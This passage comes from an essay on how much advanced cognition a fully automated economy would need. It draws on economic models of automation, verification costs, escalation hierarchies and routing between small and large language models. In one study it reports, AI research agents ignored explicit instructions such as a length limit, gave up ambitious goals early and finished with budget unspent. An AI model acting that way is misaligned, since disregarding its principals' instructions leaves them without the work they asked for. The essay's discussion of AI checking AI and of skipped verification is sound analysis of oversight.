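Human traditions suggest where trial and error would fail. Farming and traditional medicine both developed through thousands of years of it. Gwern thinks farming customs tend to be reasonably good because harvests give regular feedback and the causes are fairly direct, although modern methods still raised yields enormously. He thinks hardly any traditional medicine works beyond simple treatments such as setting bones, because patients often recover anyway and nobody can easily tell why.

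He also doubts that today's firms can evolve much. They vary, and some go bankrupt, but a successful company can't copy itself faithfully. In a fully automated economy, companies might become software that replicates exactly, and blind selection among them would then work far better than it does now. Gwern expects this to make them much more efficient. This supports the view that advanced cognition would rarely be needed, at least for products that firms can test cheaply and often.

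### Rivals that adapt

A competitor, unlike a storm, might study the grid before striking it. Ashby extends his game to a predator and its prey, where each threat prompts a parry, which prompts a new threat. He compares inborn traits to chess openings. Many species start by growing teeth because that move has worked well enough over a very long time. A player who is satisfied keeps the same strategy, while one who does badly changes it for the next game, which also changes the set of disturbances the opponent faces.

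Suppose a guard can visit one of two substations each night, and alternates between them. A copper thief who watches for a week can then rob the unguarded one every night. The guard's employer has to find a new routine, which the thief will study too. Firms that set prices or bid for contracts by a fixed formula have the same problem. On this argument, competition keeps making stored solutions obsolete, however many there are.

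The guard could toss a coin, however. Any thief would then meet the guard half the time, even if the thief knew about the coin. Game theory shows that random strategies of this kind exist for any finite contest between two sides in which one's gain is the other's loss, and a very simple machine can carry them out. But they protect a player only against the moves considered when the strategy was worked out. The demand for thought comes from rivals who can add moves, such as a thief who sends a drone while the guard is at the gate, because the guard can't work out a response by tossing a coin.

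Even then, a player might try things at random, as the losing players in Ashby's account could, but speed matters more in a contest than in an orderly search. If one firm can find its rival's weakness in ten attempts and the other needs 10,000, the slower firm will probably go bankrupt before it learns anything. The two-level picture and the argument from rivals fit together best here, because a firm with competitors needs thinking to survive, not just to save trials. The effect has a limit, since nobody gains by spending more on outwitting a rival than the prize is worth.

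This demand for advanced cognition might end if the rivals stopped competing. A single dominant power could forbid the contests, and stable institutions could end many of them through treaties, courts that enforce contracts, or common technical standards. Much of the thinking each rival puts into a race only offsets the thinking of the others, so they all have a reason to want a way to end it.

Gwern gives a reason to doubt that this would work indefinitely. If the outer process disappears, nothing corrects the inner one when its goals drift, and he gives the Soviet Union as an example of such an economy. He thinks planners can and should rely less on outside correction as they improve, but should not give it up entirely while their targets differ from what people really want. A dominant power might therefore have to deliberately keep some competition going. It could also decline without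 anyone thinking harder, which would support neither view.

Size is also a difficulty, because by the law of requisite variety a ruler can't control more than their own capacity allows. Ashby applied this to Hitler and put his personal control over Germany at exactly one man-power, though he admitted that the claim was still untested. To control more, a ruler needs deputies, and deputies with enough freedom to be useful may compete with each other. A large AI system could have far more capacity than a dictator, so this is a weaker objection to a machine ruler than to a human one.

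Some competition can't be ended by treaty. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without any thought, and would keep doing so under a world government. A civilisation could respond to resistant strains with an automatic search through new molecules, but the search would need redesigning if the bacteria evolved a defence against the whole class of molecules being searched.

### Whether the problems run out

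Stored solutions could still replace advanced cognition if the supply of unfamiliar problems were finite, as Karl Schroeder's hypothesis that mastery turns into instinct requires. Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005), in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, raise six objections to the hypothesis. They admit that none is decisive, but they think that together the objections make the hypothesis quite unlikely to explain why we see no aliens.

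Ćirković and colleagues object that knowledge may be unlimited. They cite Gödel's theorem and later results showing that even pure mathematics is inexhaustible, along with cosmological theories in which our visible universe is a tiny part of an infinite whole. A defender of Schroeder could answer that only a finite amount of knowledge is useful, which excludes facts like the position of every molecule in a gas. Ćirković and colleagues reply that what is useful depends on a culture and its circumstances, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever says the supply is finite. For an automated economy, the defender's answer seems better than they allow, because an endless supply of theorems creates work only if somebody wants them proved.

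They also question whether an advanced civilisation would evolve by natural selection at all, because cultural change has a direction and machines may become the main form of intelligence. This objection includes Ćirković's earlier point about layered safety mechanisms. That point implies that the decline into instinct is avoidable, but it doesn't show that a society would think avoiding it worth the effort.

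Ćirković and colleagues give the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example. The most specialised animals suffered most, while the early mammals, with their unspecialised teeth and limbs, could adapt more easily. An economy of narrow machines might be vulnerable in the same way, but luck also plays a part in mass extinctions, and survival by luck doesn't show that intelligence is needed.

Their other objections are mostly about astronomy and have little bearing on how an economy would run. They argue that ancient civilisations should have left durable structures that we could detect, such as shells of collectors around stars. They also argue that biologists can't consistently hold both that intelligence is a fluke that will never recur and that selection removes it wherever it appears. The rise and decline of intelligent species also have to fit the ages of the planets. For the older planets,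 they calculate that biological evolution and technological rise and decline must together take at least 3.7 billion years. That looks easy to satisfy, since they put biological evolution on Earth alone at about 3.8 billion.

In their discussion, they distinguish an adaptation from *adaptability*. A thick coat is an adaptation to cold, and a species may lose it when the climate warms. Intelligence in the wider sense is the ability to stay adapted while conditions vary, so they argue that it isn't on a par with other traits. If they are right, mastering one set of conditions doesn't make intelligence useless. It would become useless only if conditions stopped varying, or varied only in ways that the stored responses already covered.

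## Whether people or machines would do the work that remains

As long as conditions keep varying in ways that stored responses don't cover, a person or machine has to work out new responses. Under full automation, a machine could always do this. But a machine busy with one problem isn't available for another, so a person might still be the cheaper choice.

### Comparative advantage

In 1960, the editors of a business school's anniversary volume asked the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon whether machines would manage the corporation. According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He still expected people to go on working because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a task should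 go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything.

Simon imagined computers that were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. In the time a computer took to do an hour's worth of a stenographer's work, it could do ten hours' worth of a bookkeeper's, whereas a person who took dictation for an hour would give up only one hour of bookkeeping. A firm should therefore employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By the same reasoning, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the executives should handle the grievances.

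According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, comparative advantage is the standard reply to people who fear that machines will replace them, because it implies that there can be work for everyone however productive the machines are. But it does not guarantee any level of pay. If a computer can take as much dictation in an hour as a hundred stenographers, a stenographer can charge at most a hundredth of the computer's hourly price.

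Simon thought people's greatest remaining advantage lay in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in being able to walk to wherever these were needed. Langlois builds on this to argue that people will concentrate in jobs that involve ambiguity and surprise, and machines in jobs with a well-defined structure. A computer maker's ordering system, for example, can handle any combination of parts on its menu, but not a request for anything else. He bases the argument on cost rather than on what machines are able to do, because simplifying the surroundings is nearly always cheaper than building a machine that can cope with them as they are. Railway companies, for instance, laid tracks instead of inventing a locomotive that could climb over rocks.

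This is a good argument for the human-supply view as long as flexibility is expensive to build. It was more convincing in 2002, when a typical program did one job, than it is now that the developer of a general-purpose AI model can spread the cost of its flexibility over millions of uses. Comparative advantage could support either view. Suppose an AI system is a thousand times faster than an engineer at diagnosing an unfamiliar blackout, but a robot is only five times faster at walking to a substation and resetting a breaker. If the two jobs compete for the same machine resources, the AI should diagnose the blackout and the engineer should reset the breaker. Simon himself thought that machines would match the human brain well before they matched eyes, hands and legs.

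### What growing compute does to the division of work

Simon's example holds the number of computers fixed. The economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens when it keeps growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do any kind of work for some finite amount of computing power, or *compute*, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. Where a job is physical, "compute" also includes the energy needed to do it. The amount of any particular kind of work that gets done is

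X = L + Q/α

where *L* is the number of human hours, *Q* is the compute that the economy devotes to this work, and *α* is the compute it takes to replace one human hour. A finite *α* means that a machine can do the work, although it may be a waste of compute.

He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* is work that output can't grow indefinitely without. As the economy grows, either the amount of this work or the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics, science, decision-making and infrastructure maintenance. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and its price needn't rise without limit. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. He offers both lists only as illustrations, since the boundary will depend on what people in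 the future want.

The main result is that machines eventually start doing the work at every bottleneck. Suppose people do all the maintenance on the power grid and machines do everything else. The number of human hours is fixed, so maintenance stays the same while everything that depends on it expands. Another hour of maintenance becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute needed to do it. Machines then start doing maintenance too. With pottery, by contrast, the value of another hour might level off below the cost of the compute, in which case potters would never compete with machines.

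People may go on working in bottlenecks, but they will work alongside machines, which will determine what the work is worth. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because Ricardo's theory of trade never required both sides to specialise. When one of two countries is far larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and determines their relative price. Machines would be in the position of the larger country.

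Once machines do part of every bottleneck, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. A person's wage approaches

W = A × α

where *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces and *α* belongs to whichever of the tasks they can do takes the most compute to replace. People who do supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this. If they earned more, it would pay to automate them.

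Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of translation costs 2 dollars. However rich the economy becomes, no client who only wants the text will pay a translator more than 2 dollars an hour. The translator can earn more only in work that takes more compute to replace, because the work is harder for machines or because buyers want a person. Restrepo treats a preference for people as an addition to the compute needed. If patients would accept a machine therapist only when it used 60 dollars' worth of compute an hour to make up for not being human, a human therapist could earn up to 60 dollars an hour. He doubts that many such preferences are absolute, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. If some buyers would refuse a machine however good it was, no amount of compute would be enough and the limit on wages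 would disappear, but his assumptions exclude that case.

A wage of 2 dollars an hour needn't mean poverty. If 2 dollars of compute can replace an average hour of work, then for about 2 dollars machines can also make whatever that hour used to produce. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before automation, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. Particular workers could still end up worse off. The proof fails if production needs land or another finite resource, since people in the separate zone would have to compete for it with the automated economy. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of such resources.

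Labour's share of income fares much worse than wages. It can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where *H* is the compute that would replace all human work and *Q* is all the compute the economy has. Restrepo's rough figures are 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one person, 10²¹ for all of today's computers, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. With eight billion people, *H* is between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷, so the limit on labour's share is still close to 100 per cent. It would fall to half once computing capacity had grown between 8,000 and 8 million times. At 10⁵⁴, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

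The model sorts work by whether growth depends on it, which isn't the same as how hard it is. Delivering parcels is a bottleneck but mostly routine. Science is both a bottleneck and hard, and it is the most important case for the machine-supply view. In older models of growth, the size of the population limits technical progress, because research needs human brains. When machines can do research, compute sets the limit instead, and output in the long run grows at the rate

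g × (1 + 1/β)

where *g* is the growth rate of compute and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and *β* is 1, output grows by 40 per cent. Human scientists could still contribute, but eventually they would make up a negligible part of the total.

Restrepo gives literature and judging as examples of supplementary work, but a difficult novel or a case without precedent can demand as much thought as anything in physics. His model therefore leaves room for people to do advanced thinking indefinitely, as long as growth doesn't depend on it, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself. He ends by noting that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that the economy he describes would keep running without our work.

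### Physical limits

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that people may keep a substantial share of income by doing physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as moving around and handling objects, often take far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Restrepo's original model lets *α* differ from task to task, so Bara is wrong to claim that it assumes the same automation cost for every task. Bara does change the model's assumptions that every automation cost is finite and that compute grows without limit.

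In his numerical example, cognitive and physical work are equally important:

Y = √(C × P)

Replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. People supply a billion hours of work a year, and the economy starts with 10²² operations a year, a number that grows continuously at 20 per cent a year. Machines can take over all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years but can't take over the physical work until year 92. Between those dates, labour receives half of all income, and afterwards its share falls to zero. If machines could never do the physical work, labour would keep its half permanently.

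If machines can never do some of the work, the economy isn't fully automated, so that version of the reply describes a different situation. Limited compute is compatible with full automation, since machines could be able to do any task but lack the capacity to do all of them at once. But Bara's condition for the limited-compute version is demanding, because the human hours in a physical bottleneck must be worth more compute than the entire economy will ever have. In his example, capacity must never pass 10³⁰ operations a year, whereas Restrepo's figure for the very long run is 10⁵⁴ a second. If compute stopped growing at some enormous level, labour's share would stay above zero in Restrepo's formula too, but it could be far too small to notice.

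In a related argument about *intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu say that extra intelligence adds less and less when the physical side of the economy can't keep up, and that the work left for people is mostly physical. In Bara's formula, doubling cognitive work while physical work stays the same raises output by only 41 per cent. The limit is stricter where thinking can't substitute for physical work at all. If a grid has only one ship for laying undersea cable, and it is already busy every day on the best possible route, better planning adds nothing.

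These arguments could explain why people still have jobs, but they give little support to the view that people would do the hard thinking. The exception is physical work in unfamiliar surroundings. A technician who wades into a flooded substation has to work out what is safe to touch. Simon regarded brain, hands and legs as a single system that goes wherever it is needed. If robots were scarce and the technician were going anyway, it might make sense to have the technician diagnose the fault too. But with a good radio link, an AI system could diagnose it and tell the technician what to touch.

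### Checking the machines' work

The most direct case for human thinking is that someone has to check what the machines produce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of getting a machine to do a task with the cost of verifying the result. Compute and accumulated knowledge keep driving down the cost of automation. Verification depends on human time and experience, and sometimes on waiting for results, so its cost falls much more slowly. The two costs divide work into four zones:

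| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone. Suppose an AI system redesigns the grid's protection against a storm that comes once in fifty years. The saving is immediate, but nobody may learn for decades whether the design works, and if it doesn't, much of the loss will fall on people other than the firm that installed it. Firms therefore have a reason to skip the check. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous but much of it isn't what anyone wanted.

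They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Experts acquire their judgment by doing routine work when they are young, and machines are taking over that work. Today's experts are also recording what they know, and those records help train their replacements.

Catalini and colleagues argue that having one AI system check another creates false confidence because the two systems will have the same blind spots. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. Only 1 per cent of faults would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent would if they missed the same faults.

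This is a good reason not to rely on copies of a single model, but a weaker reason to think that the checker must be human. Developers could build checkers on different principles or test results against reality, and for some problems a simple program can confirm the answer. People also share blind spots. Under full automation, machines can by definition do every valuable task, which would include most checking. Catalini and colleagues raise the possibility that machines will explore unmapped territory as easily as mapped. People would then be left to decide what they want and take responsibility for it. They wouldn't need to be cleverer than the machines to do this, just as someone can be the final authority on whether a garden is the one they had in mind without being cleverer than the gardener.

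Checking doesn't always require advanced cognition either. Anyone can check a completed sudoku much faster than they could solve it. Checking a new explanation for a blackout may be nearly as hard as finding one, because the checker has to consider what else could have caused it. So even if people kept the job of checking, only some of it would require hard thinking.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) made a similar case from the experience of software engineers. He divided their work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and being accountable for the product. AI speeds up the building, but that was perhaps only a third of the work to begin with, so a project that once took three months would still take two even if building took no time. He also thinks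 the work of deciding and delivering is, if anything, growing. Because AI is better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, he expects people to move from building systems to evaluating them.

Narayanan adds that agents' capability has improved much faster than their reliability. For models released over about two years, his team found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks is much more useful than one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on every task, because a firm can give the first agent just the tasks it can do. Yet both score 70 per cent on a typical benchmark. He thinks that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, trusted with high stakes, or fully automated, but not all three.

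These are mainly arguments about the next few decades. Narayanan expects the economy to take that long to reorganise around AI, and he points out that employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable even though AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. But he allows that in the distant future, people working with AI may no longer be able to outperform AI working alone. His prediction about human work is therefore compatible with machines eventually doing all the hard thinking.

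### Agents and open-ended research

Research is a useful test because it is bottleneck work that requires advanced cognition. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on the questions graded the results.

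Each agent had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of access to AI models, additional computing for experiments, and full use of the web. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had performed best in trial runs. They did all the engineering without human help, but both reviewers firmly rejected the papers:

| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
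| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents failed even though they proposed directions close to those that the human authors had taken. They rejected these directions after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standards. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

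The AI reviews in these runs bear on whether AI can be trusted to check AI. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers weren't falsely confident in these runs, and they identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The problem was that the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of looking for a better approach.

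Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred the methods they had used themselves. Narayanan, a co-author, had already argued that AI is weak at this kind of work. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

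Blind review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, would remove some of the bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An AI developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. An AI-written paper passed blind review for a workshop in 2025, but that doesn't show much about how often such a system produces good research.

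Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents outperformed human experts at optimising a GPT-2-level language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In tasks like these, an agent can keep trying changes and see which ones raise the score. That method helps little with choosing which hypotheses to test or recognising when to start over. People currently do much of the hard thinking in AI research because machines aren't yet good enough at it. Of the reasons for people to do such work, this is the one most likely to disappear.

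### Ability, preference and law

People may do a piece of hard thinking because they are better at it, because someone prefers a person, or because the law requires one. Under full automation, machines can do every task, so any advantage people still have in ability is a matter of cost. In Restrepo's model, people then still have work, but they do a vanishing share of the work that growth depends on.

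Preferences for human work could last much longer. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but the automats of the 1950s, which sold meals from machines, failed to displace waiters, as Langlois notes. A waiter's work seldom involves much advanced cognition, but some buyers pay specifically for human thought. People still watch grandmasters play chess although a program could play better moves, and a reader may want a novel because a person struggled to write it. Such demand could keep many people thinking hard in an economy that didn't otherwise need them to.

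Laws can keep people in a job even when buyers would choose a machine. Narayanan notes that regulation often prohibits productive uses of AI outright, in many cases for good reasons. He also thinks that letting AI systems own and run companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the systems did what their designers intended, so he would presumably keep such restrictions however capable machines became. In terms of Restrepo's model, a legal requirement to use a person means that no amount of compute can replace that person. A society could insist on human judges indefinitely if judging is supplementary work, as Restrepo suggests it may be. But if the reserved work is a bottleneck, the pressure to change the law would keep rising along with the value of each human hour.

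Suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to approve every new substation, and each approval takes eight hours. If construction doubles every ten years while the number of engineers stays the same, each engineer will have 32 times as many approvals after fifty years, which leaves 15 minutes for each. Grid growth could slow, or the engineers' fees could rise until someone changed the law. Otherwise, the engineers will probably sign whatever the AI system recommends, and the law will no longer secure the human thinking it was meant to require.

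## How far a cheaper system can go before it needs a more capable one

In the substation example, the law requires every design to go to an engineer, even ordinary ones. Without that law, a cheap checking program could approve most designs and leave the rest to the engineer or an expensive AI system. Passing on a case that a cheaper system can't solve is called *escalation*, and it largely determines how much advanced cognition a task needs. If only one design in a hundred is unusual, only that one needs an expert, provided that something can identify it.

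### One expert for many workers

The standard model of escalation describes human workers and comes from the economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). Garicano asked how a firm should divide up knowledge when it is costly to match a problem with someone who can solve it. He proposed a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and refer the rest to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

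The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of the model that shows how many workers one expert can serve. Let *z* be the fraction of problems that a worker can solve alone, and *h* the expert time that each referral takes, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. Then *n* workers keep one expert fully busy when

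h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose each worker gets one problem an hour, solves 95 per cent of them, and refers the rest to an expert, who spends a quarter of an hour on each. Each worker then needs 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 hours of expert time per hour, so one expert can serve 80 workers. If the workers learn to solve 99 per cent, one expert can serve 400, which reduces the number of experts needed by four-fifths. The same gain of four percentage points would matter much less for less capable workers, since going from 50 to 54 per cent only raises the number of workers per expert from 8 to about 8.7.

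The example keeps the length of a referral fixed, which is probably too optimistic. Workers who can solve 99 per cent of problems themselves are likely to refer only the hardest ones. If each takes the expert a full hour, the expert can serve only 100 workers. A referral also takes the expert's time even when the expert doesn't know the answer.

beSpacific's *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016), which reprints the abstract of a journal article on US lawyers, estimates that working in hierarchies of this kind raises the lawyers' productivity by at least 30 per cent. In the model in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), low-skilled workers in a hierarchy learn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone. For machines, this suggests that a cheap system can stay narrow as long as help is available, much like Millidge's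 specialists.

### AI as worker and as expert

Ide and Talamàs add a technology that turns compute into AI agents, all with the same knowledge. The effect on people depends on how much knowledge the agents have. "Basic" AI has as much knowledge as the workers did before it arrived, so it takes over routine work and some people move up into problem-solving. "Advanced" AI has as much knowledge as the experts did, and the least knowledgeable experts move down into routine work. In their model, if AI can give advice but not do the work itself, total output is lower, but the least knowledgeable people do better because the AI helps them without competing for their jobs.

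An expert who supervises AI workers earns

n × (s − a)

where *s* is the fraction of problems the expert can solve, *a* is the fraction the AI can solve, and *n* is the number of agents the expert can supervise. The unit is the value of one solved problem, and the formula assumes that compute is plentiful. With quarter-hour referrals, an expert who can solve 99 per cent of problems and supervises agents that can solve 95 per cent earns 80 × 0.04 = 3.2. If the agents improve to 98 per cent, the expert can supervise 200 of them but earns only 200 × 0.01 = 2. At 99 per cent, the expert has nothing to add as a supervisor.

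In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people always gain from AI, but only because Ide and Talamàs assume that some people can solve problems the AI can't. Under full automation that assumption fails, and machines could pass hard cases to other machines instead. The main model doesn't include this because its AI agents are identical, so none can solve a problem that another can't. In an extension with several AI systems, Ide and Talamàs find that firms use only the best one when the systems need similar amounts of compute. Firms use weaker systems only if those need far less compute.

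Today's models differ enough in price that trying a cheap one first can save money even if it usually fails. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares AI agents that work with data, using list prices from 6 October 2026. A basic run costs 8.46 dollars per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model, a ratio of about 154 to one. If an operator can always see when the cheap model has failed, trying it first saves money whenever it succeeds on more than about 0.65 per cent of tasks (0.055/8.46), so even a model that failed 99 times in 100 would be worth trying.

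### The cost of a missed case

That calculation, like Garicano's model, depends on failures being visible. In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help, but a cheaper system may give a wrong answer and carry on.

Suppose a cheap system handles 10,000 fault reports on the grid at a cost of 1 each, and 500 of them need an expert who costs 100. If the system recognises all 500, the total cost is 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000, compared with 1,000,000 for having experts handle everything. Now suppose it fails to recognise 50 of the hard cases, and each does 10,000 of damage. The total rises to 555,000:

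| | Cheap system | Experts | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts handle everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| All 500 hard cases recognised | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| 50 hard cases missed | 10,000 | 45,000 | 500,000 | 555,000 |
| 50 missed, but only 100 cases are hard | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 515,000 |
| 25 of 500 missed | 10,000 | 47,500 | 250,000 | 307,500 |

The last two rows compare two ways to improve the cheap system. Raising the share of cases it can solve from 95 to 99 per cent saves only 40,000 if it still misses 50. Halving the number of missed cases saves 247,500, even if the system gets no better at solving faults. If it missed 95 or more, having experts handle everything would be cheaper, assuming the experts never made mistakes.

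The system can also be too cautious. An unnecessary referral wastes 100, while a missed case costs 10,000, so it should escalate whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds

100 / 10,000 = 1 per cent

If a mistake cost only 200, the threshold would be 50 per cent. When mistakes are expensive, the cheap system has to distinguish cases it will get right 99.5 per cent of the time from those it will get right 98 per cent of the time, which may be harder than handling most of the cases.

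### Routing between small and large models

Developers already use a form of escalation with language models. A program called a *router* chooses which of several models should answer a request. The best possible router would always correctly predict which models would succeed, and researchers can work out what it would choose by running every model on every request.

*LLMRank* (2025) reports such a calculation for RouterBench, a set of 34,623 test questions with answers from 11 models. The ideal router would send 52.8 per cent of the questions to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the questions are multiple-choice or school mathematics, and the models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole economy. But it shows that even a fairly weak small model can be the best choice for a large share of the work.

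The most expensive model isn't always the best one to escalate to. *VL-RouterBench* (2025) tests models that handle images as well as text. Its two commercial models cost far more than several open ones but were no more accurate on average. An ideal router, which picks the best model for each question, had the highest accuracy of all at very low cost because different models fail on different questions.

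The models of Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg and of Ide and Talamàs assume that an expert can solve everything a worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and allows a person to have more knowledge of one subject and an AI system more knowledge of another. Together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone, but neither is more capable in every subject, so there is no obvious next level to send a problem to. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) has a separate pool of models for each situation. One pool has 20 small models of similar size, where a router can gain only by exploiting their different strengths, and the other has 13 leading models that differ widely in ability and cost.

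Real routers have to guess which questions need the larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studies a simple rule that sends the large model the questions on which the small model is least confident, with tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the large models scored 26 to 33 percentage points higher than the small ones, so escalating the right questions could have improved results a lot. On the harder MMLU-ProX-Lite, the large models also did better than the small ones but answered only 24 to 29 per cent of questions correctly, so they would have got most of the questions sent to them wrong.

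A good router therefore has to predict both whether the small model will fail and whether the large one will succeed. If both would fail, it should send the question to neither. For a fault in an automated grid that neither model can handle, the sensible response might be to shut down the affected line and wait, which a simple rule could do.

The router can be a small model. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) tested models with one to four billion parameters at sorting incoming requests by type. The best, Qwen-2.5-3B, sorted 79.3 per cent correctly and typically took about a second. The larger DeepSeek-V3 sorted 83 per cent correctly but exceeded the preset time limit. The experiment didn't test whether better sorting leads to better answers. Still, the gap of less than four points suggests that recognising a problem's type may need much less ability than solving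 it.

### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

Recognising the type of a problem is easier than knowing whether one can solve it. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a task at a computer's command line before they took any action. All of them were overconfident, and two small models with nine billion parameters were worse than the large GLM-5.2. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points:

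| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

This complicates escalation because the small model has to decide when to ask for help. However, consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If a model's estimates are always about 40 points too high, an operator can subtract 40. The gap grew by only two or three points on the harder tasks, so a correction worked out on one set of tasks might have been roughly right for the other. No correction will help if the model gives the same estimate for tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

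Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

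In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned one dollar for each task it completed and lost one dollar for each it accepted but failed. The experimenters chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half by the fifth offer.

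Sonnet's profits rose even though it became no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. It could already do so to some extent, but its estimates had been too optimistic for it to use that ability. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from the estimates. This is encouraging for operators because a stricter threshold for accepting work can substitute for better self-knowledge.

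The third experiment tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have started work, by asking for a new estimate after every step of 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded and slowly on those that failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. Models that reason before answering gave no better estimates than the others, although several of the Sonnet models' estimates improved after they submitted an answer and looked back at it.

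The first two experiments had to be run with hidden reasoning switched off, because a model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its estimate. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer leading models. More importantly, models failed many of the tasks in all of these experiments. An average error of 13 points on such tasks doesn't show whether a system can tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one, as the fault-report example requires. Testing that would take thousands of cases with very few failures, and tests on real outages are rarely that large.

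### Passing the expert's answers down

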